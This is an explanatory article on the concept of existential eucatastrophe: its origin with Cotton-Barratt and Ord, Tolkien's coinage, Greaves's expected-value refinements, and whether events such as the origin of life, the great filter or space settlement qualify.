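# Existential eucatastrophe

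## Where the concept comes from

An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which the long-term future has much more expected value than before. Suppose an asteroid big enough to kill everyone is heading for the Earth, and the only mission that could deflect it has a one in ten chance of working. If the mission works, daily life goes on much as before, but the outlook for the coming thousands or millions of years has improved enormously. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, named such events in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page technical report. They meant the term as the counterpart of "existential catastrophe", an event that ruins the long-term future, such as human extinction.

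The expected value of the future is the average value of the ways it could go, weighted by their probabilities. The asteroid case has two possible futures, a long and flourishing one with a value of 100 and extinction with a value of 0. Before the mission, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. After it succeeds, assuming for simplicity that there are no other threats, the expected value is 100. The increase is so large only because success was unlikely. If the mission had been 95% likely to work, the expected value would have risen only from 95 to 100, and few people would want a special term for such a small increase.

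### From extinction to lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord came across the concept while trying to define its opposite, existential catastrophe.

The simplest definition that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord considered is that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They liked its clarity and advised people to keep saying "extinction risk" when that is what they mean. But they thought the definition missed something, which they illustrated with their Example A. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades and the last people die. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe and the takeover is not. That seems to place the disaster thousands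 of years too late. Once nobody could remove the regime, something was eventually going to end humanity, and most of what made the future worth having was already lost.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, had defined it more broadly from the start. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he called a risk existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he again included both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. This definition fits Example A well, since the potential is lost when the regime takes over. But the loss must be permanent. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an "endurable" risk,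 however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

In Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent other existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, so by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe took place. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attributed this problem to treating potential as something a civilisation either has or lacks, when the takeover reduces humanity's potential without removing it.

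Bostrom has a partial defence here. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the 2013 wording strictly defines an existential *risk*, and a regime that is almost impossible to escape certainly threatens a permanent loss. The definition therefore still supports the advice to prevent the takeover, but it leaves open whether the takeover, once it has happened, was the catastrophe.

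Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover in Example B is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, whatever follows, because most of the expected value is lost. If the slight chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. The next section discusses the harder questions of how large the fraction must be and whose probabilities to use in the average. The wording of the definition has changed slightly. Readers discussing the report on the web forum LessWrong, in the thread *Existential risk and existential hope*, quoted a version with "most expected value" where the text now has "a large fraction".

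Writers on existential risk had already used expected value to argue that the risk matters. Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or a hundred million, lives in expectation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord in effect made expected value the test of what counts as an existential catastrophe. According to Greaves, most of the literature still defines existential catastrophe by lost potential, and Ord returned to that language in a 2020 book. Greaves thinks the two approaches are equivalent once "potential" is given a sensible meaning.

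If a civilisation's potential means the value of the best future still open to it, potential can shrink or stay the same, but it can never grow. Expected value can rise as well as fall, because it is an average over possible futures. In Example B, if people overthrow the regime against the odds and civilisation recovers, the expected value lost in the takeover returns. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe this as an existential catastrophe "balanced out" by a later gain. They named such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, which they defined as an event that causes there to be much more expected value after it than before. The definition doesn't require an earlier fall in expected value, and their first candidate from real history was the origin of life.

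Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves questioned whether the gain needed its own name. Bostrom's definition measures humanity against the best it could reach, so failing to bring about some great improvement already counts as a catastrophe, and preventing catastrophes already includes pursuing such improvements. They defended the new term on the grounds that people think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, we can easily say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen, but it is much more awkward to describe a catastrophe lasting billions of years in which nothing occurred. This is a modest defence, because it justifies the word as an aid to thought but leaves open whether seeking gains would lead anyone to act differently from someone who is only avoiding losses.

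### Tolkien's word

J.R.R. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" in an essay on fairy tales. According to the scholar Verlyn Flieger's guide to the essay, also titled *On Fairy Stories*, it began as a lecture he gave at the University of St Andrews in March 1939. *The Hobbit* had been out for a year and a half, and he was writing the early episodes of its sequel. He revised and expanded the lecture for publication in 1947.

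In *On Fairy Stories*, Tolkien held that tragedy is the true form of drama and its highest function, and that the opposite is true of the fairy tale. He could find no word for that opposite, so he coined "eucatastrophe" by adding the Greek *eu-*, "good", to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn in the plot. The turn is joyous, unlike the downward turn in Greek drama. One of his examples is a verse in which a woman has served a sleeping man for seven years, climbed the glassy hill for him and wrung out his bloody shirt. She pleads with him to wake and turn to her, and he hears her and turns. Tolkien also found a eucatastrophe in *The Hobbit*. In a letter to his son Christopher in November 1944, summarised in Tolkien Gateway's *Letter 89*, he said he knew the story had worth because of the emotion he felt at Bilbo's cry that the Eagles were coming.

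Tolkien also coined the word "dyscatastrophe" for sorrow and failure, and insisted that without the possibility of these there could be no joy of deliverance. Flieger goes further, saying that disaster must be imminent and believable for the reversal to have its full effect. Tolkien described the turn as a "miraculous grace" that is "never to be counted on to recur".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had to keep Tolkien's improbable turn for the better, because a good outcome that was already nearly certain adds almost nothing to expected value when it happens. They kept his believable threat only in a looser form. Prospects must be poor beforehand compared with what they become, but no one has to be in danger. A lifeless planet, for example, can have poor prospects even though no one there is at risk.

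Cotton-Barratt and Ord left out the element of grace in Tolkien's concept. Tolkien was writing as a Christian and applied the word to history as well as fiction, calling the birth of Christ "the eucatastrophe of Man's history" and the Resurrection the eucatastrophe of the story of the Incarnation. The religious setting matters to some of his readers; Toner's *Catastrophe and Eucatastrophe* approaches Tolkien by comparing the kinds of fiction that go with theism and with naturalism. In the 2015 report, God plays no part. An existential eucatastrophe may result from luck or from decades of planning, and nobody has to feel joy at it or even notice it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also concluded that people should seek existential eucatastrophes as they strive to avoid existential catastrophes, which would be odd advice about Tolkien's kind because it comes unearned.

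The existential version of the concept also drops the happy ending. In their footnote on the word, Cotton-Barratt and Ord place the turn at the end of fairy tales. Tolkien remarked in a parenthesis that no fairy tale has a true end, but for him the turn still brings the consolation of a happy ending and denies "universal final defeat". A rise in expected value does not rule out such a defeat. The people who overthrow the regime in Example B might fall under another one a century later. Their escape would still have been an existential eucatastrophe, because the definition compares only the prospects just before and just after the event.

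### The argument over "existential hope"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord called the chance of an existential eucatastrophe existential hope, and described it as "upside risk on a large scale". It is the counterpart of existential risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, introduced the term "existential hope" on 10 January to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In the comments he explained that earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", which had the right meaning. Somebody then pointed out that the word is very obscure, and that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad. English has no equivalent of "risk" for the chance of something good. The new term was meant to give at least roughly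 the right impression to someone who had never seen it before.

The term "existential hope" drew an objection within a day or so. On 11 January a commenter said that it sounds like the opposite of existential *despair* and could add to a confusion that was already common. Another commenter had the same complaint about Bostrom's original phrase, "existential risk", which they had first taken for a concept from existentialism. They would have preferred "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits", but thought "existential risk" would be hard to replace. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he had not noticed the problem. He thought it was worth knowing about but not necessarily serious enough to abandon the term.

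People then proposed other names. "Existential reward" was poorly received. "Existential dream", or "x-dream", did better, and Cotton-Barratt liked its connotations and granted that it was easier to grasp than "existential eucatastrophe". But a dream doesn't sound like something one can increase or decrease, as a counterpart to "existential risk" must. "Existential potentiality" meets that requirement, though its proposer conceded that it was awkward to say. Other suggestions were "existential opportunity", "existential profit" and "existential gain". The person who offered the last two thought they sounded mercantile.

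Cotton-Barratt's test was a good one, but commenters in the thread had trouble keeping to it. The one who favoured "existential dream" had treated existential hope, which is a probability, as the same thing as existential eucatastrophe, which is an event. Others used the new vocabulary for whatever they would like to see happen. One listed x-dreams that ranged from worldwide veganism to drought-resistant crops and an end to anonymous shell companies. On 23 January another described "my x-hopes" as success criteria for the effective altruism movement, though a success criterion is not a probability. Less than two weeks after the post, commenters were already starting to use "existential hope" in the everyday sense of hope, as an attitude or the thing one hopes for.

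The authors' colleague Anders Sandberg later adopted that sense. In a post from the end of 2018, *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, he still tied existential hope to the possibility of existential eucatastrophes, but he also called hope a mental state and explained that Christian theology counts it as a virtue because it is the antidote to despair.

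## How the definition works

Cotton-Barratt and Ord required "much more" expected value after the event than before, but didn't say how much more. Greaves more specifically defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the existing expected value of humanity's future.

Greaves sets the zero point for this comparison at immediate but painless extinction, so the value of humanity's future is what the world would lose if humanity painlessly died out now. The happiness of distant aliens doesn't count, because it would exist either way. "Humanity" is short for intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, so our successors count even if they belong to another species.

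Greaves mentions in a footnote that the threshold could be stricter, requiring an increase of "many times" the existing value. She credits this version to Ord and does not choose between the two. They give different results when the odds are even. If the future will be worth either 100 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, its expected value is 50, and a lucky toss adds another 50. That gain equals the existing value, so it meets only the weaker threshold. The unlikely asteroid mission, with its tenfold rise, meets both.

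The choice of threshold is connected to how large a loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90% of expected value, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Recovering from a 50% loss means doubling what is left, while recovering from a 90% loss means multiplying it by ten. Someone who reserves "catastrophe" for 90% losses can therefore adopt the stricter threshold for eucatastrophes and still count every full recovery from a catastrophe as a eucatastrophe.

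### The tyranny in numbers

Greaves gives her own version of Example B, the global tyranny that humanity will probably never escape, and puts the chance of overthrowing it at about 1%. Neither she nor Cotton-Barratt and Ord assign values to the possible futures, but suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100 and a permanent tyranny 0. If the takeover came as a complete surprise, expected value was 100 beforehand. Afterwards it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so the takeover has destroyed 99% of it. If people then overthrow the regime, expected value returns to 100, a gain of 99 times its value under the tyranny. If their last chance fails, it falls from 1 to 0, which is Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second catastrophe.

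The second catastrophe depends on the tyranny being almost worthless. Suppose life under it is bleak but still worth 5. Expected value after the takeover is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Escape would still multiply this by about 17, but losing the last chance of escape would only lower it from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16%, which few people would call a large fraction.

### How likely a eucatastrophe can be

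The escape multiplied expected value by 100 because it had a 1 in 100 chance. In general, if success has probability *p* and leads to a future worth *V*, and failure leaves nothing, expected value is *pV* before and *V* after success, so success multiplies it by 1/*p*. This is the reasoning behind Cotton-Barratt and Ord's remark that passing any "great filter" is an existential eucatastrophe. A great filter is a very improbable step in the development from dead matter to a spacefaring civilisation.

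If failure leaves something of value, there is a limit to how much success can multiply expected value. For example, if success is worth 100 and failure 10, success can multiply expected value by at most 10, however unlikely it was.

A related result limits how much existential hope there can be. Suppose no possible future is worse than extinction, so expected value never drops below zero, and let *q* be today's probability that expected value will at some point reach *k* times its present level *E*. Today's expected value is an average over the ways things could go. The cases where expected value reaches *kE* contribute at least *q* × *kE* to that average, and the other cases contribute zero or more. So *E* is at least *qkE*, and *q* is at most 1/*k*. For example, a tenfold rise has at most a 10% probability, and a hundredfold rise at most 1%.

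This is an application of Ville's inequality, a 1939 theorem about quantities that can't go below zero and don't rise on average. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025) restate it in modern form in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* and point out that the worst case is a single all-or-nothing attempt to reach the threshold. The tyranny is such a case, with one escape attempt that has a probability of exactly 1% and brings a hundredfold gain if it succeeds.

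Existential catastrophes have no equivalent limit, so a claim that one is likely may be correct. In the tyranny case, there is a 99% chance that the remaining expected value will disappear. But anyone who says that a tenfold eucatastrophe is likely has made a mistake, usually by leaving that likelihood out of their estimate of the future's current expected value.

### When reducing risk and increasing hope are the same thing

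Greaves uses an abstract model to compare gains with losses. Let S be some proposition, such as that humanity settles space. The future is much better if S is true than if it is false, and even if S is false it is much better than extinction. She gives no figures, but the expected value might be, for example, 100 if S is true, 10 if S is false and 0 if humanity goes extinct.

| Probability of S | Expected value now | If S turns out true | If S turns out false |
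|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | multiplied by 6.9 | loses 31% |
| 50% | 55 | multiplied by 1.8 | loses 82% |
| 95% | 95.5 | multiplied by 1.05 | loses 89.5% |

If S has a 5% chance of happening, it would be an existential eucatastrophe, but its failure would make too little difference to be a catastrophe. If the chance is 95%, S is close to being the status quo, so its failure would be a catastrophe but S itself would no longer be a eucatastrophe. At probabilities in between, both labels apply, and making S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

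The overlap depends on the thresholds. If a eucatastrophe requires a gain many times the existing value, S no longer qualifies at 50%. If a catastrophe has to destroy more than 90% of expected value, the failure of S is never a catastrophe in this example, since even a fall from 100 to 10 destroys only 90%.

The labels also don't affect the value of promoting S. Each percentage point of probability adds 0.9 to expected value, whether it takes S from 5% to 6% or from 95% to 96%, but that 0.9 is a larger share of humanity's existing expected value when S is less likely. Preparation can even be the eucatastrophe. If a breakthrough raises the probability of S from 5% to 50%, expected value nearly quadruples, from 14.5 to 55, before S has happened. If S then happens, expected value less than doubles, from 55 to 100.

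Greaves adds a complication about what counts as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event in the ordinary sense, but never founding one is not, because there is no moment at which it happens. So space settlement might be an existential eucatastrophe even though never achieving it is not an existential catastrophe. An event that made settlement far less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. But if the chance of S gradually falls from 50% to zero over a thousand years, expected value falls from 55 to 10, and no single event may have caused the loss. Bostrom's definition has less trouble with this case because, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord remarked, it counts a missed eucatastrophe as a catastrophe.

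### Whose probabilities count

An event can change expected value only by changing the probabilities of possible futures, since the value of each future stays the same. The definition therefore depends on whose probabilities they are, and on what it means for an event to change them.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord said they had objective probabilities in mind. When their report was discussed on LessWrong in January 2015, a commenter imagined people who do not know that a comet is about to hit the Earth. Their estimate of the future's value is high but falls sharply when they find out about the comet, so the discovery seems to fit the definition of an existential catastrophe. Another commenter drew the absurd conclusion that people should then avoid looking into existential risks. Cotton-Barratt replied that he and Ord had specified objective probabilities so that such discoveries would not count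 as catastrophes.

Someone then asked where objective probabilities come from. Cotton-Barratt said that this was a tricky problem with a large literature, and that the definition was deliberately not tied to any one answer. He personally thought of an objective probability as roughly an average of the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers. The questioner thought that averaging subjective guesses would only give a subjective result. Cotton-Barratt then suggested dropping the word "objective" and imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed. This works well enough for the comet but leaves open how much the observer knows. An observer who knew everything would never change their mind, so nothing would ever raise or lower expected value.

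Greaves finds the same difficulty in the idea of objective chance. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, and no event could be an existential catastrophe or eucatastrophe. She therefore considers chances at a higher level of description. At that level, a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if the underlying physics is deterministic, and President Kennedy could put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But there are many higher levels, from chemistry to social science, and they may give different chances. Greaves leans towards using evidential probabilities instead, which measure how likely something is given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time.

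We can't simply track evidential probabilities as they change over time, because after extinction nobody is left to have any evidence, so nobody's estimate falls. Greaves instead asks what would happen to today's probabilities if we suppose that the event occurs, which we can do in two ways. She compares them using a case called Secret lock-in, in which a dictatorship has taken over the world. People reasonably hope to overthrow it, but advanced AI has made it permanent, and only the inner circle knows. The question is what happens to expected value if everyone finds out.

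Suppose people put the probability of a permanent dictatorship at 20%, and freedom is worth 100 and permanent dictatorship 0. Their expected value is 80. *Conditioning* means keeping only the possibilities in which the event happens and scaling up their probabilities. People would probably find proof of permanence only if the regime were permanent, so conditioning on the discovery takes expected value from 80 to nearly 0, and the discovery counts as a catastrophe. *Counterfactual imaging* means working out what the event would bring about. Finding proof would not make the regime any more permanent, so imaging leaves the probability at 20% and expected value at 80, partly by including cases in which the proof is misleading. Greaves prefers this result because the catastrophe was the takeover, and the discovery only reveals it. She doesn't think counting the discovery as a catastrophe would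 do much practical harm.

The same reasoning applies to good news. Suppose people believe that the dictatorship is almost certainly permanent, and then learn that its surveillance system broke down years ago. Conditioning on the news might multiply expected value a hundredfold. Imaging leaves expected value unchanged unless the news changes what happens, for instance by starting a revolt. Likewise, deflecting an asteroid can be an existential eucatastrophe, but discovering that it was always going to miss cannot.

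The 1/*k* limit holds for conditioning, and for chances that shift over time, but it can fail for imaging. In an artificial example, a regime has a switch with an even chance of being connected to its surveillance system. If someone pulls a connected switch, everyone goes free and the future is worth 100; otherwise it is worth 10. Everyone knows that the regime will let people pull the switch only if it is disconnected. Nobody will escape either way, so the expected value is 10. But imaging on the pull keeps the even chance that the switch is connected, which gives an expected value of 55. The pull therefore counts as a 5.5-fold gain with a probability of 50%, although the limit would allow a gain that large a probability of at most 18%. It also counts as a eucatastrophe, even though everyone knows that if it happens, it will achieve nothing.

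Past events raise a further problem because today's evidence already includes them, so supposing that they occurred changes no probabilities. Greaves suggests judging a past event by the probabilities that held just before it. That works for a dictatorship that took over in 2010, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main historical example is the origin of life, and no one existed before then to have any evidence. Calling the origin of life a eucatastrophe therefore requires either objective chances or the probabilities an imaginary observer would have assigned.

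### Disputes about value

Some of the 2015 objections were about value rather than probability. One LessWrong commenter complained that the definition depends entirely on the word "value", which means different things to different people. He said that irrefutable proof that Christianity was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. Another commenter thought the definition assumed something close to utilitarianism. Cotton-Barratt replied that value was deliberately subjective. He thought it appropriate that what counts as a catastrophe depends on a moral framework, and said the definition is not tied to any particular one. He granted that defining catastrophe as extinction has the advantage of avoiding this issue.

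The reply is fair, but it means two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether something was a eucatastrophe. The same is true of Bostrom's definition, since people also disagree about which future developments are "desirable".

A different worry was that an event could greatly reduce expected value by removing a small chance of enormous value. A commenter said it might be odd to call this a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that Bostrom had exactly this situation in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of colonising the galaxy, but that chance accounts for much of the expected value, and losing it would be a catastrophe even if billions of people went on to live good lives.

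Under this definition, an event can be an existential eucatastrophe even if it most likely makes no difference to how things turn out. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 100,000 and a 99% chance of one worth 100. The expected value is 1,099. An event that raises the 1% to 2% nearly doubles the expected value, to 2,098, and so meets Greaves's lower threshold, but there is still a 98% chance that the better future never comes.

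### When the ratios fail

All these comparisons assume that expected value is well above zero, which may not be true if some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or −100, with probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%. Its expected value is 1. Moving just one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one triples that to 3. The 1/*k* limit also fails, because the original expected value has a 50.5% chance of rising a hundredfold, from 1 to 100.

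If the expected value is negative, say −50, multiples make no sense, because many times −50 is worse than −50. Ignoring the minus sign doesn't help much. Painless extinction would raise the expected value from −50 to 0, a gain as large as the original figure, so it would count as an existential eucatastrophe. Some people with very pessimistic views might accept that, but the term was hardly meant to cover such a case.

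Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. People may doubt this because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. She thinks they would need a different benchmark, and for those worried about animals she suggests the intrinsic value of human lives alone. A fixed benchmark like this would also work for gains, so that an event would be a eucatastrophe if it added that much expected value, whatever the starting point. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's looser wording also works when the starting value is negative, since 50 is much more than −50.

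Expected value may also fail to exist. Anders Sandberg raised this problem in an earlier post on the same blog as *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, and Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that it matters in practice. He imagines civilisation spreading into separate clusters, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and life in them may turn out good or bad on average. Every possible future in this model has a finite value, but enormous values are too likely for the expected value to be defined. In a simplified version, the "Aquila game", the probability density of a value *v* shrinks roughly as 1/*v*<sup>1.5</sup>. Calculating the expected value means multiplying this density by *v* and adding up the results, but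 the product shrinks only as 1/√*v*, so the total is infinite. The good futures contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. Giving this model any probability above zero makes the expected value of the whole future undefined, and then no event can raise it.

Sandberg suggested fixing this with stochastic dominance, under which one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. This can show that an event improved the outlook even when there is no average value to compare. But it can't rank two prospects if one has a better chance of a decent future and the other a better chance of a magnificent one. It also doesn't measure how large an improvement is, which the definition of a eucatastrophe needs.

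Wilkinson's preferred repair, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off equally improbable extremes at both ends, takes the average of what is left, and then makes the cuts smaller and smaller. In its extended form, it compares two prospects by applying this method to the difference between them. He admits that it violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. It also implies that if the future resembles a version of the Aquila game tilted towards good outcomes, the slightest increase in that tilt is worth more than any finite benefit to people now. Almost any lasting improvement in the odds would then be large enough to count as an existential eucatastrophe.

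Wilkinson discusses, but does not endorse, the alternative of being sensitive to risk by giving less and less weight to each extra unit of value at the extremes. Greaves allows for this by saying that people who reject expected value can put their own measure into her definitions. Large gains can then be distinguished from small ones again, but their sizes depend on the weighting. If weight grows as the cube root of value, which is slow enough to give the Aquila game a finite average, a guaranteed improvement from 1,000 to 1,000,000 is a tenfold gain instead of a thousandfold one.

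## Which events might qualify

An existential eucatastrophe must have been fairly unlikely beforehand, and much of the future's value must have depended on it. A coin landing on its edge doesn't qualify because, though unlikely, it hardly matters, and neither does tomorrow's sunrise, which is enormously important but practically certain.

Besides the origin of life, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest multicellular life and intelligence, but only "to the extent that they were not inevitable". Greaves adds the industrial revolution, and names space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future examples. She lists them without arguing for any of them.

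### The great filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) starts from the fact that space looks dead. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and he expects our descendants to do the same in space, since a few willing colonists are enough even if everyone else stays at home. He gives them a more than one in a thousand chance of starting, within a million years, to spread through the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Once such an expansion is too big for any single disaster to destroy, only another civilisation of the same kind could stop it. Colonists would also leave visible traces, such as solar collectors surrounding stars. Yet astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see very well by lifeless processes, so it seems that no life from the billion trillion stars in the visible universe has reached this stage.

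Hanson lists nine steps on the way to colonising space: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and the colonisation itself. Scientists have plausible accounts of how each step could happen fairly easily. But if all these accounts were right, somebody would have colonised our solar system by now, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. Hanson calls the combined difficulty of the steps the Great Filter.

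Passing the filter is an enormous eucatastrophe for the planet. If one lifeless planet in a million gets through, and the others never contain anything of value, getting through multiplies the expected value of that planet's future by a million. It matters much less for the universe as a whole, because a one-in-a-million step will happen in a great many places among a billion trillion stars, and one more success hardly changes the total. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote only that life may have greatly increased the expected value of "the planet's future".

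Hanson worried mainly about where the filter lies. The easier it was to get this far, the harder the rest must be, so evidence that life evolves readily is bad news about our prospects. Given such evidence, the origin of life would no longer count as a eucatastrophe, but lasting settlement of space would be a huge one. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, give the example of discovering ancient life on Mars, which would not itself be a catastrophe but would be bad news because it would make an early filter less likely.

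Mills and colleagues also report that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky. This answers only part of Hanson's argument, which also rests on the fact that nobody has colonised our solar system.

### How improbable were the past steps?

Fossils show roughly when the main steps in evolution happened, but the timing is a poor guide to how hard they were. Hanson gives the example of someone who has an hour to open five combination locks in order by trial and error, when the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. They will almost always run out of time, but in the rare cases where they open all five, the third lock takes an average of 0.20 hours and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. We are in the position of someone who has opened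 every lock, because on planets where a step failed there is nobody to study the fossils.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) accounted for this selection effect in a statistical model of four steps: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. Each step can happen only after the one before it, and then has a constant chance of happening per year. They assumed almost nothing about how long each step takes on average, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude between the time a bacterium needs to divide and 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. They then updated these weights using the dates of the steps on Earth.

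Before the dates were considered, 18% of the weight was on rates that give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of completing all four steps while it remains habitable. With the first life dated to 3.8 billion years ago, that share fell to 0.03%. The weight on rates that give a chance below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe, rose from 29% to 89%.

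These tiny probabilities come partly from the starting assumptions. The dates fit an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a million trillion, so the assumed upper limit on the waits largely determines how small the chances are. But a 1 in 10 chance is low enough for a eucatastrophe, which is far less extreme than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. In a version with three steps, even 10% weight on the view that intelligent life had better than a 10% chance would require ruling out average waits above about 40 billion years, which is eight times as long as the Earth stays habitable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that limit unrealistically strict. If they are right, at least one past step was probably a eucatastrophe, though the combined figure doesn't show which.

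Their conclusion reverses under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours possible worlds with more observers. Our existence is then evidence that intelligent life evolves easily. The LessWrong post *SIA doomsday* also concludes that the filter is probably ahead of us, because many more civilisations reach our stage if the filter comes late. Its simple example starts with three equally likely positions for the filter and ends with odds of 3 to 2 that it is still to come. Realistic numbers of planets would make the odds far higher. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the assumption supports almost any theory, however bizarre, that includes enough observers.

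Multicellular life is the weakest of the 2015 candidates. It has evolved independently more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't consider it astronomically rare. Some biologists consider animals an exception because their cells can swallow other cells, but Mills and colleagues count at least four other living lineages with comparably complex bodies.

Mills and colleagues think the other steps may have been likely too. A step can look unique because the evidence of other attempts has disappeared. The ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, acquired their own machinery for photosynthesis 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Biologists know of only three such species. If the same thing had happened over half a billion years ago and the species had died out, nobody could tell. The first organisms to take a step may also have filled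 the available niche and kept later ones out.

Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of intelligence by the slow build-up of oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably provided that for only the last 9% or so of the Earth's history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea by making the late steps impossible until oxygen levels rose. Even then, over 60% of the weight fell on rates that would give intelligent life less than a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance. But that result depends on the same assumptions about very long waits, and the test doesn't address lost evidence. Mills and colleagues claim only to have found a testable alternative to the "hard steps" view, not to have disproved it. If they are right, neither life nor intelligence was a eucatastrophe on a planet that started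 out like Earth, though getting such a planet may have been unlikely.

Researchers disagree about how much the early origin of life on Earth shows. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, uses a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, only about 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. He calculates the minimum odds that life starts quickly by dividing the lifespan of the biosphere, 5.3 billion years, by twice that delay, which gives 13 to 1. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also gets a figure above 10, by assessing the evidence from the standpoint of a time when Earth was still lifeless and there was no selection effect to correct for.

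*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) concludes that life's early start on Earth still doesn't rule out life being very rare. One reason is that Kipping's odds only multiply a person's prior odds, so someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against a quick start would still be at about 77 to 1 against. Kipping adds that the date of the common ancestor may be wrong and that planets like Earth may be rare. The origin of life could therefore have been close to certain once the Earth had oceans, but very unlikely when the solar system was still a cloud of dust. In that case, whether it was a eucatastrophe depends on which moment counts as "before".

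### Inventions that were coming anyway

The industrial revolution raised living standards and allowed the population to grow enormously, but it may have added little to the expected value of the long-term future. If another country would otherwise have industrialised a few centuries later, the delay would hardly matter on a scale of millions of years. Hanson gives a comparable example from exploration, in which imperial China closed itself off for a time and competing peoples in Europe filled the gap. The industrial revolution was a eucatastrophe only if humanity could easily have stayed agricultural for good, or if the way it happened put the world on a better course that will last. It also led to nuclear weapons and other technologies that could end civilisation, so it may even have lowered the future's expected value.

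Somebody raised the same problem about future technologies in the 2015 forum discussion of existential hope. A commenter had proposed using whole brain emulation (running a person's mind on a computer) to eliminate death and pain, and automating all the work needed to keep everyone comfortable. The other person objected that these technologies would add a great deal of expected value in the medium term but perhaps not in the long term, because people would probably develop them at some point anyway. The commenter agreed and replied that what matters in the long run is which lasting state the world ends up in.

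Even if brain emulation is inevitable, emulated people might not get decent lives and legal protection. They could instead belong forever to whoever owns the computers. If the decent outcome was unlikely, securing it could be a eucatastrophe, even if developing emulation was not.

Whether space settlement would qualify depends largely on how likely it was beforehand. If the odds were as low as one in a thousand and most of the future's possible value lies in space, a lasting expansion could multiply expected value by hundreds. But if any civilisation that survives the next few centuries will go on to settle space, the main uncertainty is survival, and settlement itself would add little. A base that relies on supplies from Earth would not qualify in either case, since a disaster on Earth would destroy it too. Settlers would also take their institutions with them, and a tyranny that had spread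 to a thousand stars would be very hard to overthrow.

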